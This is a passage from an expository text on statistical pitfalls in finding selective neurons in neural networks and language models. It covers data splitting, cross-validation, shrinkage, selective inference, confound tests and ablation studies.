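Splitting the data reduces the power of the search. With 100 inputs per class in each part, a neuron with a true d of 0.5 would reach |z| = 5.1 in the selection part only 6% of the time, compared with 46% in the undivided data. But the selection part does not need a significance test, so the researcher can take the 100 neurons with the highest |z| and apply a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests in the test part. If the other neurons are unselective, the neuron with a d of 0.5 passes both steps about a third of the time.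 The second threshold again inflates the scores of the neurons that pass, so estimating their effects accurately requires a third set of inputs.

A researcher can avoid splitting the data if the selection criterion is independent of the final test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that selecting the most active units overall can break this independence if the classes differ in size. If the final test compares 40 diseases with 360 nouns, the disease average is much noisier than the noun average, so selecting units by the sum of the two averages favours units whose disease average is high by chance. For an unselective unit with the same variance in both classes, this sum has a correlation of 0.8 with the difference between the averages. The average over all 400 activations has zero correlation with that difference, so it is a safe criterion in this case.

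### Cross-validation, shrinkage and selective inference

Cross-validation makes better use of the inputs by repeating the split. With five folds, the researcher selects a unit on four fifths of the words, measures it on the rest, and repeats this with a different fifth held out until every word has been in the test part once. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone in each fold. Choosing a unit once from all the words and then cross-validating only its threshold would leave the selection bias in place.

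The search may select a different unit in each of the five folds. If it does, the average held-out score measures how well the search procedure works, not how selective any one unit is. That average can support the claim that the network contains a disease-selective unit that the procedure can find, but testing a claim about one particular neuron requires a single split or new inputs.

Shrinkage uses all the inputs and pulls each unit's score towards the average of all units. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with an SD of τ, and each measurement has a standard error of s, the best estimate is

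shrunken d = measured d × τ² / (τ² + s²)

With τ and s both 0.1, a measured d of 0.55 shrinks to about 0.28. If the assumed distribution is right, the estimate needs no further correction for the search. But it can be badly wrong if only a few units are selective. Suppose 1% of units have a true d of 0.6 and the rest have zero. The variance of the true effects is then about 0.0036, so the formula shrinks a measured d of 0.6 to 0.16, even though a unit that scores this high is almost certainly one of the selective 1%. A mixture model with a large group of units that have no effect and a small group that have real ones avoids this mistake. Lindquist mentions in the joint paper that he and Gelman had proposed a Bayesian model of this kind for brain imaging.

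Selective inference calculates the estimate and its confidence interval from the distribution of scores that passed the threshold. The correction matters most for units that barely passed. With a threshold of |z| = 5.1, a unit with a measured d of 0.55 has a corrected estimate of 0.40 and a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.72, compared with an ordinary interval of 0.35 to 0.75. For a unit with a measured d of 0.7, the corrected interval is 0.46 to 0.90, close to the ordinary 0.50 to 0.90.

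| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single split | The effect in one named unit | Only part of the inputs contributes to the estimate |
| Cross-validation | The average result of the search procedure | Different folds may select different units |
| Shrinkage | The effects in all units | Depends on the assumed distribution of effects |
| Selective inference | The effect in a unit that passed a known rule | Wide intervals near the threshold |

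Shrinkage and selective inference also require the researcher to describe the selection accurately. Someone who changed the word list twice after looking at the results can't write down the rule that led to the final unit. Testing the unit on new words still works, because those words didn't influence the earlier choices.

### An audit of 17 language models

The August 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues compared neurons' responses to numbers written as digits and as words. Its first rule was to select every neuron, direction and setting on one part of the data and score it on a held-out part. The researchers applied this rule to 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

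The audit searched one model, which it describes as representative, for the single neurons most selective for individual concepts, such as Paris. These neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the inputs used for selection and about 2 on held-out inputs. This is a loss of about two thirds, although the audit reports that selectivity "roughly halves". For several concepts, the held-out score was lower than the scores of pseudo-concepts.

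Even a d′ of 6 can be partly due to chance when samples are small. For their steering experiments, Wu and colleagues represented each concept with about three to eight sentences and compared them with ten neutral ones. If the neuron search used similar numbers, chance could account for much of the score, because with five concept sentences and ten neutral ones, the best of 147,456 unselective neurons would typically have a d′ of about 4. A held-out d′ of 2 is still large, so some of the neurons probably are selective for something, but the result comes from only one model.

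Neurons that respond to the size of a number did better when re-tested. Wu and colleagues presented sentences of the form "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and used some of the numbers to choose the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with n. On the remaining numbers, its correlation with n was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model. The held-out score is essential here too, because with 20 numbers used for selection, the best of 147,456 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of about 0.84 by chance.

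Held-out scoring did not protect them from a bias in the search criterion. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with n, the activations of all the top neurons rose or fell steadily with the number. This matched a popular theory about how networks represent magnitude, but a linear criterion ranks any neuron low if it responds most to numbers in the middle of the range. When they ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted, they found such bell-shaped responses in every model. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, these made up between 13% and 43% of the top 30 neurons. Selecting units for one kind of response therefore can't show that the network uses only that kind.

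### Confounds that survive a random split

A random split protects against choosing a unit that looked selective by chance, but it leaves any confound in both parts. If the researcher in the invented example divides the original 400 words at random, the rarity unit has an average d of 0.89 in each part, with t ≈ 6.3. The held-out result would appear to confirm that the unit responds to diseases.

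*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a broader kind of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they did not test their hypothesis against established facts. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. For a language model, the established facts include that some units respond to position, frequency or particular tokens. A new claim about a unit has to predict its activations better than a model containing only these properties.

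Testing magnitude neurons on held-out numbers doesn't remove the confounds. Larger numbers tend to be rarer in text, and those above nine have two digits, in both the held-out part and the selection part. A neuron that tracks rarity or digit count could therefore pass the re-test. Writing the numbers as words removes the digits, but "seventeen" is still rarer than "seven", so a neuron that tracks rarity could still pass. Comparing round numbers with the numbers just below them would be a better test, because people use "thirty" more often than "twenty-nine". A neuron whose response rises with magnitude should respond slightly more to "thirty", while a neuron that responds to rare words should respond less.

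A test like this breaks or reverses the link between the concept and the confound. The next table gives the expected difference between diseases and nouns for three versions of the invented unit. The unit that responds only to disease has an effect of 0.5, and the one that responds to both disease and the confound has the usual disease effect of 0.2.

| Test words | Average rarity of diseases and nouns | Rarity only | Disease only | Rarity and disease |
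|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 6 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Confound broken | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Confound reversed | 4 and 6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The original words cannot distinguish the unit that responds only to rarity from the one that responds only to disease. Reversing the confound, by comparing common illness names such as "cold" and "flu" with rare nouns, makes the predicted results for the two units differ by 1.0. There are few common illness names, but 30 of them and 30 rare nouns would give a standard error of about 0.14, so the predictions would be seven standard errors apart.

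The unit that responds to both diseases and rarity has a negative difference in the reversed set, even though diseases raise its activation. The researcher should therefore predict the size as well as the sign of the difference at equal rarity, for example that it will be at least 0.1, and estimate it with an adjustment chosen in advance. Deciding beforehand what would count as a failure also prevents the researcher from narrowing the claim to "chronic diseases" to fit the results.

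Other changes of context target other confounds:

- A new template tests whether the response depends on one sentence frame. It is most informative if the disease name appears in a different grammatical role and at a different position.
- A new genre can separate diseases from medical surroundings. The researcher could compare disease names in novels with everyday nouns in medical abstracts. A unit that responds to medical text would be more active on the nouns.
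- A new language can change the spelling while keeping the meaning. French is a weak test because "asthme" and "diabète" resemble the English names. Chinese is stronger because it shares neither the roots nor the alphabet.

A test in a new context is more informative when the unit passes than when it fails. If a unit responds to English disease names but not to Chinese ones, it may detect English spellings, or the network may represent diseases separately in each language. The researcher can then claim only that the unit responds to diseases in English, and still has to rule out spelling as the explanation in some other way.

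### Ablation as a separate question

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the unit. Ablation can show this, and its results often don't match measures of selectivity, as in the small image networks of Morcos and colleagues. Removing highly selective units from a larger network trained on ImageNet was also no more harmful than removing others.

The negative relation between selectivity and importance in the CIFAR-10 networks may partly reflect depth. Selectivity was higher in later layers, while ablation did more damage in earlier ones, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, the negative relation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that class selectivity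 is a poor guide to importance than that selective units matter less.

Ablating one unit can also miss information that the network uses, because other units may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* by changing how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. They trained image classifiers to minimise

loss = classification error − α × average contrast index

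where a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, setting α to −1 reduced the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a CIFAR-10 network, reducing the index by a factor of about 20 cost only about two percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

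The network could have kept the same selectivity in weighted combinations of units, which the penalty did not target. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last layers. Image classifiers can therefore work well without much class selectivity in single units. A network trained without the penalty may still use its selective units.

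Overall accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating a class-selective unit reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred. Gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. For a suspected disease unit, the researcher should measure how well the network predicts text that depends on knowing that a word names a disease, and compare this with its predictions for equally rare words of other kinds.

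AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, obtained a much stronger effect by ablating many units at once. They adapted a test that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language regions. They gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. They then ranked the units by the t value for sentences against non-words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 131,072 units to rank.

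Ablating the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in the Llama model, noticeably reduced performance on three language benchmarks across ten models (d = 0.8). Ablating the same number of units chosen at random from the rest had little effect (d = 0.1). Five models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish after the top 1% of units were ablated. When 1% of units were ablated at random instead, four of these models still produced "jumps over the lazy dog", and the fifth produced "jumped over the lazy lamb".

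This is compatible with the results from image networks. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed groups of units, so redundancy among single units mattered less, and they tested a much broader property than membership of one class. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between single units and groups when they tried to induce a concept. Fixing the activation of one highly selective neuron degraded the text without producing the concept, but adding a direction that involved many units did produce it.

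However, the random units are a lenient control, because they may have smaller activations than the language-selective units, come from less influential layers, or both. Language models often have a few coordinates with extremely large activations, and setting one of these to zero can disrupt almost any output. If sentences and non-words affect such coordinates differently, the coordinates could rank among the most language-selective units without having any special role in language. Better controls would be to ablate random units matched on layer and typical activation, or to ablate the units that respond most strongly to non-words relative to sentences.

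Sentences also differ from strings of non-words in ways other than being language. They contain familiar words, common token sequences and a coherent topic, and their words are easier to predict. The tokenizer may also split non-words into more tokens, so the last token, where the researchers recorded the activation, would be at a later position.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the chosen units on fresh sentences and non-words, and on several new kinds of input, including scrambled sentences, which keep the words but not the grammar, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with non-words. The units' responses resembled those of human language regions, which respond most to ordinary sentences and least to scrambled non-words. A unit that responds to predictable text could show the same order. However, the units responded less to computer code than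 to sentences, which counts against this explanation because code is often highly predictable. Regressing the units' activations on surprisal would test the explanation directly.

The ablation results don't establish whether the units are specific to language, because almost every task for a language model involves reading text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand the instructions for any other task. In a person, damage to the language regions can leave arithmetic intact, which is much better evidence of specialisation.

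They also looked for units specialised in reasoning about other people's beliefs, again with a test from neuroscience, but found them in only some models. This test had just ten stories per class, so even in a network with no such units, the top 1% of units would have a d above about 1.1 by chance. Some of the mixed results may therefore come from selecting the wrong units. Testing the chosen units on held-out stories would show whether they respond to beliefs.
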